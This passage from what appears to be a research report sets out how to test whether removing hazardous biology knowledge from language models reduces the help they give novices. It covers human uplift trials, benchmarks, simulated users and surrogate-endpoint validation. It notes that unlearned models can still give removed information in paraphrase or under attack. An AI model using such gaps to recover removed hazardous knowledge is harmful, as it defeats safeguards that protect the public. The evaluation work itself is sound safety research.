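A better response is to use a stronger model. Researchers could apply unlearning to a large open-weight model, but the result would apply only to unlearning, not to filtering. Testing filtering would require training a large model twice, with and without the filter, which would be much more expensive. A model whose hazardous parts can be removed avoids the second training run, because researchers can test the same model with and without those parts. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* tested such a method on models including Google's Gemma 4.

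The organisers could first run a small pilot with only the internet-only and intact-model arms, and choose tasks where the model helps. Some tasks will show uplift in the pilot partly by luck, so the uplift will usually shrink in the main trial. The main trial therefore needs to measure the intact model's uplift again. The organisers should also state in advance how much uplift they must find before anyone interprets the comparison between the two versions.

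### Computer tasks and crossover designs

Uplift is easier to detect on a written test than in lab work. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices in Zhang and colleagues' study scored 5.1% with the internet only and 27.7% with models. If removal halved that gain, bringing the score down to 16.4%, a trial would need about 207 answers per arm to detect the effect, instead of 775 people. Ruling out more than 5 points of remaining uplift would take only about 240 answers per arm, because success rates near zero vary less than rates near 50%. But a 5-point margin is far more permissive here. It would let the success rate almost double, from 5.1% to 10.1%, whereas in cell culture it would let the rate rise by less than a tenth.

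Each person can also answer many questions. Answers from the same person are partly redundant, because an able participant tends to do well throughout. If each person answers $m$ questions and the correlation between any two of their answers is $\rho$, the number of answers has to rise by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

If each person answers 10 questions and the correlation between answers from the same person is 0.1, each arm needs 1.9 times as many answers as it would if all the answers were independent. That raises the number from 207 to about 393, which takes about 40 people per arm. A university could run a trial of this size.

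A crossover design further reduces the number of participants needed because each person works under more than one condition, so differences in ability largely cancel out. In a removal trial, each person would use the intact model for one set of problems and the reduced model for another, in random order. If participants' results in the two periods have a correlation of $\rho$, the trial needs $(1-\rho)/2$ times as many participants as one with separate arms, or a quarter as many when $\rho = 0.5$.

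Someone who learns a hard-to-find fact from the intact model still knows it after switching to the reduced one, which makes removal look less effective. The two sets of problems must therefore depend on different facts. People who use both versions may also notice which one knows less, which would break the blinding. This design suits laboratory work poorly, because manual skill gained on any task carries over to the next.

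Gupta and colleagues tested an Amazon model by asking three groups of participants with a little scientific training to write plans for fictional attacks. One group worked without a model throughout, and another used one from the start. The third, a crossover group, planned without a model on the first day and revised with one on the second. This design separates help in creating a plan from help in improving an existing one. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group they came from. Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

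Creating a plan may depend more on recalled facts, while revising one may depend more on reasoning about text the user supplies, which filtered models can still do. A removal trial could therefore find a large effect on first drafts and a small one on revisions. Gupta and colleagues couldn't separate the model's help with revision from the benefit of extra time, because their control group didn't return for the second day. A removal trial should have separate groups revise with the original model, the filtered model, and only the web.

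A desk trial is the sensible first step, because a laboratory trial is unlikely to find an effect of removal if people write equally good plans with both versions of the model. If the plans differ in quality, a laboratory trial becomes worth its cost.

### Safe tasks that depend on the missing knowledge

Researchers can't ask novices to make a dangerous virus, so they use safe tasks that require similar skills. Active Site used cells free of human pathogens, a laboratory strain of bacteria and a virus that doesn't cause disease. It kept the tasks separate so that they didn't combine into anything hazardous. An ethics board approved the protocol, and a second board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the results.

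Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the Los Alamos pilot, add that a task has to stay safe under any likely mistake. This is especially important with a reduced model, which may invent an answer that the intact model would have known. The task must also be hard enough that most of the control arm fails, leaving room for uplift, and it must resemble something a plausible attacker would need to do.

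Safe tasks cause a problem in removal trials that they don't cause in ordinary uplift trials. A precise removal method deletes hazardous knowledge and keeps harmless knowledge. Growing human cells, for example, is routine in medical research, and a developer would want the reduced model to help with it. A safe task uses only harmless knowledge, so people should do equally well with both versions of the model. The trial would then find no effect because the method had worked, while a crude method that also removed ordinary virology knowledge would look more effective.

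Researchers could avoid this by removing a harmless subject instead. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, and Roland and colleagues included a rare programming language. A trial could use the same removal method on an obscure but harmless laboratory technique or a little-known piece of software, then give people tasks that depend on it. No participant would see anything dangerous, and the researchers could publish everything. They could also pick a subject on which the intact model gives large uplift, which would solve the problem with the previous trials.

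The result would apply to weapons only as far as the stand-in resembles them. The missing facts would have to be about as hard to find on the web as the hazardous ones, and about as closely tied to the knowledge the model keeps. Vaccaro and colleagues propose describing tasks along several dimensions and checking whether results on one task predict results on tasks close to it on those dimensions, before applying them to a dangerous task. They suggest that a stand-in should explain at least a quarter of the variation in held-out results ($R^2 > 0.25$, where $R^2$ is unrelated to the removal effect). That threshold is low for a decision about weapons, and no test on safe tasks can confirm that the results carry over to the dangerous one.

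The alternative is a written trial on real hazardous subjects, in which participants write plans that nobody carries out. This tests the knowledge that developers actually remove. But participants given the intact model would receive the information the developer is trying to keep from people, so the trial would need screened participants and secure computers, and much of the method would stay unpublished.

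### Cost and timing

METR reports that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. A trial therefore costs about as much as building a leading benchmark. Reusing a benchmark can be cheaper than running another trial, but METR notes that most benchmarks now become too easy for models within months.

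METR also says that most of a trial's costs are fixed and that adding another model is "straightforward" once participants are in place. This is true of the logistics but less true of the statistics, because a third arm needs its own participants. Dividing Active Site's 153 participants among three arms instead of two would have cut the chance of detecting the cell-culture difference from about 41% to 29% in a two-sided test. At the trial's average cost of about $12,400 per participant, a trial with 2,325 people would cost $29 million. The real figure would be lower because the fixed costs would be spread over more people, but it would still be far above the $1.9 million that Active Site's trial cost. METR's claim holds best for desk trials in which each participant tries both versions. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* estimates that a computer-based study costs roughly $10,000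 for each new model.

Staff and time may be harder to find than money. Active Site needed four people working full-time for more than a year, and companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. METR proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year alongside the faster tests that companies do before each release. Results for a removal method would stay relevant longer than results for a particular model, because developers can apply the same method to the next model. They would still become outdated, since a model that reasons better may work out more of the missing knowledge.

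METR's schedule also relies on a company being able to tighten its safeguards if a trial gives worrying results after release. For models with public weights, the trial would have to come before release.

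## Cheaper proxies for a human trial

A trial large enough to measure the effect of removal could cost many millions of dollars, so developers will usually have to rely on cheaper proxies for uplift measured in people. Loss on hazardous text and scores on WMDP questions are the cheapest, but they measure only a model's knowledge. Harder benchmarks, graded plans, small human studies, forecasts and simulated users are meant to come closer to measuring what a person would achieve. Researchers have compared some of these with what people actually did, with mixed results. Nobody appears to have compared any of them with the measured effect of removing knowledge from a model.

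### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest learning from past trials how uplift depends on benchmark scores, then predicting a new model's uplift from its scores alone. Their regression has the form

$$U \sim \beta_1 BM_1 + \beta_2 BM_2 + \dots + \beta_n BM_n,$$

where $U$ is the uplift ratio, $BM_i$ is the model's score on benchmark $i$, and $\beta_i$ is the change in predicted uplift when that score rises by one unit. For biology, the benchmarks might be graduate-level exams and a test of how reliably the model follows instructions. Each prediction would cost only the price of running the benchmarks. Developers could save human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift crosses a threshold.

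The existing trials are too few and too different to fit such a regression well. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of people doing harmful tasks with a model, and four of them report no uplift figure. Only Anthropic's trials repeat roughly the same task with several models:

| Task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan how to acquire a biological weapon | 2.1 in one trial, 1.5 in another | 1.7 | 2.5 | – |
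| Reconstruct a virus (on paper) | 1.32 | – | 1.82 | 1.97 |

The two ratios for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the planning task differ by 0.6, more than half the gap between the best and worst models in the second trial. With that much noise, a slope fitted to three or four models means little. A regression with a constant and two benchmarks would fit any three models perfectly, even if their uplift ratios were random numbers.

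A regression meant to predict the effect of removal needs data from reduced models, not just more trials of ordinary ones. METR notes that many benchmark scores appear highly correlated across subjects, so a model that does well on virology usually does well on other subjects too. Suppose that every model in the data has the same score on hazardous biology, $H$, as on a general test, $G$, and that the uplift ratio, $U$, rises steadily with both. Then $U = 1 + H$ and $U = 1 + G$ fit equally well. For a reduced model with $H = 0.3$ and $G = 0.8$, the first equation predicts an uplift ratio of 1.3 and the second predicts 1.8. The data can't show which is right, because no ordinary model has that combination of scores.

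### Benchmarks of practical laboratory work

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about practical problems in virology experiments. It cost about a fifth as much to build as the Active Site trial, and running it on another model requires no participants. Zhang and colleagues used a format for this and similar tests in which the answer is the full set of correct statements from a list of four to ten. Guessing helps much less than on WMDP, because someone marking statements at random would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right one time in 1,024.

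The evidence linking this test to uplift varies with the users' task. Models greatly improved novices' scores on its questions, but models of the same generation gave Active Site's novices no clear advantage in the laboratory. Even outside the laboratory, a model's score alone doesn't reliably predict how well its users do. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices using models did worse than the models alone on some tests and better on others.

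A low score may be more informative to a developer than a high one. Companies used to treat models that scored below experts on biology benchmarks as lower risk, but METR points out that they can't do so now that models beat the experts on most of those benchmarks. Removing hazardous knowledge might let companies make that argument again. If a reduced model failed the virology test even with a search tool, and after serious attempts to recover the knowledge, it would probably be little help with that kind of troubleshooting.

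Newer benchmarks use messier material. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data, on November 6, 2026. According to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), OpenAI built the tasks from real experiments with the enzyme-design company Ligo. They include photographs of plates, microscope images and instrument readings, and the model has to spot errors and judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion. GPT-6 Astra scored 66.7% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.8%. In one task, Astra correctly distinguished two patterns in an image but matched them to the wrong samples, so it chose the wrong sample to continue with.

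An error like that could delay a novice by weeks, so BioBasicsBench covers a kind of help that question-and-answer tests miss. But reading a plate or a gel is ordinary laboratory knowledge, which a precise removal method should not affect, so a reduced model should score about as well as the intact one. The benchmark is therefore better suited to checking for unwanted damage than to measuring whether removal worked.

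Models can also fail to use knowledge they have. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records from 20 real laboratory projects, up to the point where the scientists had to choose the next experiment. (LAB-Bench is an older, separate test.) The best two agents met about 41% of the criteria for a good decision. They interpreted the earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. A user might supply such a hint by accident, and the score without hints would then understate the help available. If removal has worked, the same hint should help the reduced model much less. Testing both models with and without hints would add little to the cost of any benchmark of this kind.

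Simulated experiments may overstate a model's ability. DeepTech also describes AI Scientists' Last Exam, in which seven models designed a total of 4,079 experiments for two automated laboratories to run. On tasks such as finding a recipe for a target colour, GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 in simulation and 16.46 with real equipment. These tests don't measure uplift, because nobody was using the models' advice, but they are a reason to distrust a proxy that replaces the laboratory with software.

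### Graded plans and answers

A written plan shows whether a model can combine facts into advice, which separate test questions don't. Experts can grade plans that people write with a model's help or that the model writes alone. Gupta and colleagues had experts score each part of an attack plan for accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales and estimate its chance of success. Technical and operational specialists graded separate aspects, and both groups estimated the whole plan's chance of working.

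The estimate for the whole plan matters because averages hide fatal errors. Suppose that a plan has five necessary steps, four with a 90% chance of success and one with a 5% chance. The average is 73%, but if the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is

$$0.9^4 \times 0.05 \approx 3.3\%.$$

Removing one essential fact could produce just such a plan. Its average grade would drop a little while its chance of success nearly vanished.

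Pass marks can exaggerate a change in scores. In *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues tested models on 750 research tasks written by experts. The best model earned an average of 57.6% of the points but passed only 36.1% of the tasks. A model needs 70% of the points to pass a task, according to OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026). If removing hazardous knowledge lowered the score on every task in some group from 72% to 68%, the group's pass rate would fall from 100% to zero, although a user might hardly notice the difference.

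Expert time is the main cost, so some researchers have tried to replace it with a language model. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) built an automated grader that scores written protocols for common laboratory techniques, and used it on 11 models. In preliminary checks, it applied the scoring rubrics as well as human experts did. Persaud and colleagues want a more rigorous study before anyone relies on this result, and say their rubrics still need work on matters such as the order of steps.

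Agreement with experts doesn't show that a grader catches the errors that ruin a plan. If 10% of plans contain a fatal error, a grader could miss half of those errors and still agree with a perfect expert on 95% of plans. Experts may also disagree with each other, as Meta's did. A direct check would be to insert known fatal errors into good plans and count how many each grader finds.

Such a check is especially important when testing removal, because a reduced model may fill the gap in its knowledge with a plausible invention. A grader that lacks the missing fact may accept the invention, so the reduced model shouldn't grade its own plans. Fluency could also mislead graders. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the answers participants wrote with models were longer and more structured, but slightly less clear.

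High grades for plans written with a model's help are evidence of uplift only if people without the model also wrote plans for comparison. In Gupta and colleagues' study, graders rated some model-assisted plans as equivalent to expert instruction in more than one of the four weapon categories, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift.

### Short tasks and partial progress

A small human study still measures how people use the model and costs much less than a full trial, but a few participants can determine its result. The AI company Reflection compared its Beam model with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, by asking novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that with only 20 participants, a single submission could substantially change a group's average. If each model had ten users, one person scoring 50 points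 higher would raise that group's average by five points.

Reflection concluded from this study that neither model gives novices material uplift, citing the small sample and an outlier. But a small sample and an outlier are reasons to call the result inconclusive. Even if the two models help equally, both could help a great deal.

Small studies are more useful for observation. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, researchers watched novices work and identified several points where controls might limit misuse without blocking legitimate work. Watching ten people use a model with hazardous knowledge removed could show whether they notice its gaps and where they look for the missing facts.

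Shortening the task can also distort the measured uplift, because help from a model can take time to have an effect. Zhang and colleagues recorded participants' best answers at regular intervals. On most problem sets, scores with models kept rising while scores without them hardly changed, so stopping early would have understated the uplift. On the long virology task, scores with models fell slightly over time, so stopping early can also overstate it.

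Asking participants how well they did is even cheaper but unreliable. When participants were completely confident in an answer, they were right about 45% of the time with models and 35% without. They most often named explanations and finding information as the most useful kinds of help, and only 12% named error detection. But Zhang and colleagues' analysis suggested that correcting major errors may have contributed more to the gains.

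A trial needs fewer participants if it measures partial progress through a longer task, because far more people reach an early step than finish. With the same formula and error rates as for the removal trial, detecting a rise in completion from 5% to 10% takes about 430 people per arm, while detecting a rise from 40% to 55% at an earlier step takes about 170.

However, an earlier step is a useful proxy only if it predicts completion. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues found that participants with access to the model were ahead at nearly every recorded step but not in finishing the core sequence. Recorded steps can also be misleading. Rodriguez and colleagues found that participants received credit for choosing the right DNA after requesting several pieces, so a useful milestone should be one that people can't pass by trying every option at once.

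### Choosing a safe substitute task

To choose a safe substitute for a dangerous task, Vaccaro and colleagues propose rating both tasks on 18 characteristics. Four describe the thinking involved, such as complexity and expertise; six cover fields of knowledge; four cover resources such as tools; and four cover risk, such as how easily others would detect the activity. With $\mathbf{v}_p$ as the ratings of the substitute, $\mathbf{v}_t$ as those of the target and $\mathbf{w}$ as the weight given to each characteristic, the similarity is

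$$S = \frac{\mathbf{w}^{\top}(\mathbf{v}_p \odot \mathbf{v}_t)}{\|\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{v}_p\|\,\|\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{v}_t\|},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A second equation turns similarity into the probability that the substitute is valid, meaning that uplift on it has a correlation of at least 0.25 with uplift on the target:

$$P(\text{valid} \mid S) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_0 - \beta_1 S}}.$$

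In the worked example, the safe task is designing a protocol to make a harmless protein from mail-order materials, and the target task is planning how to acquire dual-use biological materials. The two tasks have similar ratings for thinking, knowledge and resources but very different ratings for risk, as a safe substitute should. Their similarity is 0.78, and the probability of validity is 88%.

These numbers are illustrative, because Vaccaro and colleagues assumed $\beta_0 = 0.75$ and $\beta_1 = 1.59$ instead of estimating them from data. At those values, a substitute with a similarity of zero would have a 68% chance of being valid, and one with a similarity of 1 would have a 91% chance. The standard for validity, a correlation of 0.25, is also low. A substitute that just meets it explains about 6% of the variation in uplift on the target, compared with the 25% they ask for elsewhere in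 the paper. Doubling every weight in the formula for $S$ would halve the similarity, so anyone using the formula would first have to fix the scale of the weights.

Real values for $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ would have to come from trials that measured uplift on both tasks in many pairs. Researchers are trying to avoid such trials for dangerous targets, so they would have to use pairs of safe tasks and assume that the same relationship holds when the target is dangerous.

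A removal study would need to rate tasks on at least one more characteristic, which is how much they depend on the removed knowledge. Two biology tasks could have identical ratings on all 18 characteristics even if one required a fact from the forget set and the other required only textbook biology. Uplift from an intact model might be the same on both tasks, but removal would reduce it only on the first.

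### Forecasts of trial results

Asking people to predict a trial's result requires no laboratory and can cover trials that nobody has run. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the Active Site results were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare their median predictions for completing the three core tasks with the actual results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The last column divides the second figure by the first.

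| | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters' medians came closest to the actual success rates, the virologists' were furthest away, and the biosecurity experts' fell in between. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small, though this ordering held in more than 75% of their resamplings of the data.

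The ranking is less clear for uplift. The virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but their medians imply the smallest ratio of the three, which is the closest to the actual result. A ratio of medians can differ from the ratio a typical forecaster had in mind. All three sets of forecasts imply a benefit that the trial didn't find. The actual ratio is very uncertain because only nine people finished.

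Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the results. They estimated the probability that a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their median prediction for a repeat of the trial was that 7% of novices with models would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

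The forecasters also considered a hypothetical trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with models and 5% without. That fivefold uplift raised their median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.7%. But they may have taken the hypothetical result as a sign that models had become more capable in general. Removing hazardous knowledge would leave most of that general capability in place, so it might not halve the risk even if it eliminated the uplift.

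Forecasts are most useful as a record of what people believed before a trial, which shows how much they should learn from it. They did poorly here as a replacement for the trial. Forecasters predicting a removal effect would have even less evidence, because they would have no earlier removal trials to consult.

### Language models in the role of novices

The cheapest way to include a user is to have a language model play a novice who asks the model being tested for help and then attempts the task. Researchers could run thousands of these conversations, with both the original model and the version with hazardous knowledge removed, without recruiting anyone. Studies that compare simulated users with real ones have so far covered ordinary tasks, not hazardous biology.

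Some results with simulated users are encouraging. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) used 909 conversations in which people worked with a model on maths tutoring or document writing. When the simulators had a profile of the user's background and writing style, their ratings of the assistants had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with people's ratings, which is good enough to rank assistants roughly. But uplift depends on success rates, and a rank correlation doesn't show whether simulated users succeed as often as real ones.

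In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared how often an AI customer-service agent succeeded in 165 airline and retail tasks when 451 people played the customers and when 31 simulators did. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all the relevant information at the start, seldom seemed unsure, and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake instead of complaining as people would. The agent therefore succeeded more often with them than with people.

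To measure the error in outcomes, Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaged the gap between simulated and human success rates:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{5} \frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\hat{p}_{\text{sim}}(b) - \hat{p}_{\text{human}}(b)\bigr|.$$

Here $S_b$ is the set of tasks at level $b$, $N$ is the total number of tasks, and the two $\hat{p}$ values are success rates. The gap was about 8 points between different groups of real people and 10 to 22 points for the simulators reported in detail. The best simulators were therefore not much worse than a second group of people. But the removal effect in this report's running example is 8.8 points, which is smaller than the best simulator's typical error.

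A simulator may not overstate success equally with the intact and the reduced model, so part of that error may not cancel out when the two are compared. Real novices write vague prompts, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that older models performed poorly on those. A simulated novice who supplies every relevant detail would hide any such weakness in the reduced model. Simulators that seldom challenge mistakes would also give a wrong estimate of how often a person notices bad advice and turns to a search engine.

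A more basic problem is that a language model playing a novice usually knows far more biology than a real novice, possibly including the facts removed from the model under test. It could mention a missing fact in a question, or reject a made-up answer that a real beginner would follow, and either would make removal look less effective. Using the reduced model to play the novice would keep it from supplying the missing facts, but the novice and the assistant would then have the same gaps in their knowledge.

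More capable models may not automatically simulate users better. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, Zhou and colleagues found no reliable link between a model's general ability and how closely it imitated users. Simulators can also be trained on real conversations, and *ChatBench* (2025) fine-tuned one on data from people answering 396 questions with a model's help. But the four specialised simulators in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, all trained to imitate users or human-like behaviour, scored 47 to 67 on a 100-point scale of likeness to real users. The best general-purpose model scored 76, and people scored 93 when compared with one another.

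For now, simulated novices are better suited to preparing a human trial than to replacing one. Before the trial starts, researchers can use them to find tasks that the intact model can't help with at all, or questions that the reduced model refuses to answer instead of trying and failing.

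## Testing whether a proxy predicts the effect of removal

A proxy can replace a trial with human users only if the change that removal causes in the proxy predicts the change in what users achieve. A correlation between proxy scores and uplift across ordinary models can't establish this, because the abilities of ordinary models tend to rise together, whereas removal lowers one ability and leaves the others unchanged.

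### A correlation that removal breaks

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 language models' scores on ten common benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) similarly found that one weighted average of frontier models' benchmark scores captured 79.4% of the variation. When scores are this strongly correlated, a maths test might track uplift in virology almost as well as a virology test does.

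Suppose that trials with many ordinary models find the relationship

$$Y = 40 + 0.4B,$$

where $B$ is a model's score on a hazardous biology benchmark and $Y$ is the percentage of its users who complete a task. The intact model scores 75, and 70% of its users succeed. Removal cuts the score to 30, so the line predicts that 52% will succeed with the reduced model. A trial then finds 66%. The proxy predicted a fall of 18 points, and the real fall was 4.

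These figures are invented, but the mistake is easy to make because the line is accurate for ordinary models. An ordinary model that scores 30 is probably small or old. It also reasons badly and misreads questions, and its users fail partly for those reasons. The reduced model has only lost some biology. If $G$ is general ability, and $G$ equals $B$ in every ordinary model, then

$$Y = 40 + 0.09B + 0.31G$$

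fits the ordinary models just as well. With $B = 30$ and $G = 75$, it gives the 66% that the trial found. Less than a quarter of the original slope came from hazardous knowledge.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Vaccaro and colleagues call their regression of uplift on benchmark scores a "surrogate". In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in place of the outcome patients care about, such as tumour shrinkage instead of survival. Surrogates make trials shorter and cheaper, but some have been badly misleading.

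*Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) describes the best-known case. People with a certain kind of irregular heartbeat have almost four times the usual risk of dying from heart complications. US regulators approved three drugs because they suppressed the irregular beats, and more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them. A later trial enrolled heart-attack survivors whose irregular beats a drug could suppress, and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. For two of the drugs, 63 of 755 people died on the drugs and 26 of 743 on the placebos, so the death rate more than doubled even though the drugs suppressed the irregular beats.

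The same surrogate can also predict the effect of one treatment but not another. In 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments that Fleming and DeMets cite, cholesterol fell by 10% on average and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, which left overall mortality 1% higher. In a later trial, simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. Similarly, a proxy that predicts the effect of data filtering may not predict the effect of unlearning.

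### Prentice's conditions

Under the strict definition Prentice (1989) proposed in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, a measurement is a surrogate if testing whether a treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) state the working criteria as four conditions in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*. They write $Z$ for the treatment, $S$ for the surrogate, $T$ for the true outcome, and $f(T \mid S)$ for the distribution of $T$ at a given value of $S$.

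| Condition | Meaning for removal |
|---|---|
| $f(S \mid Z) \neq f(S)$ | Removal changes the proxy |
| $f(T \mid Z) \neq f(T)$ | Removal changes how often users succeed |
| $f(T \mid S) \neq f(T)$ | The proxy is related to how often users succeed |
| $f(T \mid S, Z) = f(T \mid S)$ | Models with the same proxy score help users equally, whether or not they have had knowledge removed |

The invented benchmark meets every condition except the last. An ordinary model that scores 30 gives a success rate of 52%, while the reduced model with the same score gives 66%.

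A trial with only the intact model, which scores 75, and the reduced model, which scores 30, couldn't reveal this failure because it couldn't separate the effect of the lower score from any other effect of removal. Adding an arm with a weaker ordinary model that also scores 30 would test the condition directly.

Later researchers tried to calculate the share of a treatment's effect that the surrogate explains. With $\beta$ as the treatment's effect on the true outcome and $\beta_S$ as its effect after adjusting for the surrogate, the share is

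$$PE = 1 - \frac{\beta_S}{\beta}.$$

In the example, $\beta$ is −4 points. Comparing the reduced model with an ordinary model with the same score gives $\beta_S = +14$, so the benchmark "explains" 450% of the removal effect. Real data can also produce meaningless proportions above 100%. Buyse and colleagues obtained 134% in two ovarian cancer trials.

*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a reporting guideline, describes Prentice's criteria as important in concept but of limited use in practice. One difficulty is that the last condition requires evidence of no difference, and a small trial may find no difference only because it is too small to detect one. Prentice also pointed out that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments being compared, which applies directly to removal. For example, blood pressure might be a useful surrogate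 for comparing drugs that lower it, but a poor one for judging drugs that lower cholesterol.

### Comparing effects across trials

Buyse and Molenberghs' method separates two relationships. Patients with a better surrogate result may live longer than others in the same trial, and treatments that improve the surrogate more may also extend life more when compared across trials. Only the relationship across trials shows whether the surrogate can predict a treatment's effect on survival.

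In 12 breast cancer trials with 11,955 patients, those whose tumours had disappeared after drug treatment had less than half the rate of later relapse or death. Yet *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) reports that a treatment's effect on tumour disappearance explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse or death. Survival without disease was a far better proxy. In eight trials of drugs for a particular type of breast cancer, effects on it explained 85% of the variation in effects on overall survival.

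This is partly because patients with milder disease tend to do well on both measures, whatever the treatment. Similarly, more capable language models tend to do better both on the proxy and at helping users. Doctors may also treat patients more aggressively if a tumour remains, which reduces the difference in survival. Users can compensate too, for instance by using a search engine when a model with knowledge removed answers "I don't know".

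For removal, the useful comparison is across different removals. If removal $i$ lowers the proxy by $x_i$ and has a removal effect of $R_i$ on users, researchers can fit

$$R_i = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 x_i + \varepsilon_i$$

and calculate $r^2$, the share of the variation in removal effects that the line explains. A correlation between scores and uplift across ordinary models is a different quantity and can be high even when this $r^2$ is close to zero.

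A proxy that passes this test may later become less accurate. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time before the disease worsened was once an excellent surrogate, with an $r^2$ of 0.98 across 10 trials. A later analysis of 22 trials found an $r^2$ of 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that a surrogate can weaken as more treatments become available after the disease worsens. Something similar could happen to a proxy for removal if better search tools or other companies' models gave users new ways to replace the missing knowledge.

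### Tuning a method to lower the score

Developers often train a model directly to do badly on a proxy, or choose among removal methods by their proxy scores. The easiest way to lower a score may not reduce the help users get, which is a further problem that most drug trials don't have.

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* describes how this happens with the unlearning method NPO. A model's probabilities must add up to one, so lowering the probability of one answer raises the probability of others. The paper finds that much of the removed probability moves to closely related wordings, which explains why an unlearned model can still give the same information in a paraphrase.

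The stress tests by Diamant and colleagues allow a rough check of whether a low score on the ordinary test predicts a low score under attack. On Llama-3-8B, the rank correlation between the five methods' ordinary biology scores and their highest scores under attack is 0.1. ELM had the worst ordinary score but the second-best score under attack. On Zephyr-7B, the correlation is −0.8, so methods that did better on the ordinary test mostly did worse under attack. Choosing the method with the lowest ordinary score would have worked on Llama-3-8B, where RMU did best on both measures, but on Zephyr-7B it would have meant choosing NPO, which came fourth of the five under attack. Five methods are too few for a precise estimate, and neither score measures what users can do.

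Luck can also make removal look more effective than it is. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally effective settings and chooses the one with the lowest score. If chance moves each score by about 3 points (one standard deviation), the lowest will be about 5.6 points below the average of the 20. Scoring the chosen setting on new questions would expose this false gain. But if the method had made the model bad at the question format, new questions in the same format wouldn't reveal that.

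A developer should tune a method on one kind of proxy and judge it on another, for example by tuning on loss and then grading written answers. The second proxy stays informative only if developers don't tune on it too.

### A validation study

The closest precedents, *OpenUnlearning* and *Open-MMUnlearning*, test measures of unlearning on models whose training is known. *Open-MMUnlearning* also finds the cut-off that best separates models with the target knowledge from those without it. It then compresses or retrains the models that pass this cut-off to see whether the knowledge returns. These checks can rule out bad proxies before anyone recruits participants. But they show only whether a measure detects knowledge in a model, so a validation study would still have to compare the measure with what people achieve using the model.

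Such a study could start with one capable model that gives users large uplift on a harmless stand-in subject. Researchers might apply six removal methods at four strengths each to make 24 versions. Because the versions all come from one model, their general ability should vary much less than among ordinary models. A proxy could then predict uplift well only by tracking what removal changes.

The study should also include comparisons that are likely to expose a bad proxy:

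| Comparison | What it would test |
|---|---|
| The same method used to remove an unrelated subject | Whether general damage, rather than missing knowledge, makes users fail |
| A version tuned as hard as possible to lower one proxy | Whether that proxy still predicts users' success after tuning |
| A weaker ordinary model with the same score as a reduced one | Whether equal scores mean equal help |
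| Two versions with equal scores but different results under attack | Which of the two measures better predicts users' success |

The researchers would measure every proxy on every version and run human trials on a subset of perhaps 12 versions. The subset should cover the full range of proxy scores and include versions on which the proxies disagree. The researchers would fit the relationship between proxy and removal effect on some of the 12, then publish predictions for the others before seeing their trial results.

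Researchers should hold out whole removal methods as well as individual strengths. If three strengths of RMU helped to fit the line, predicting the fourth would mostly test whether RMU's effects are consistent across strengths. But developers will want to use the proxy on methods that nobody has yet tested with human participants. Buyse and colleagues say that applying a surrogate to a new treatment involves a "leap of faith", and holding out a method shows how risky that is.

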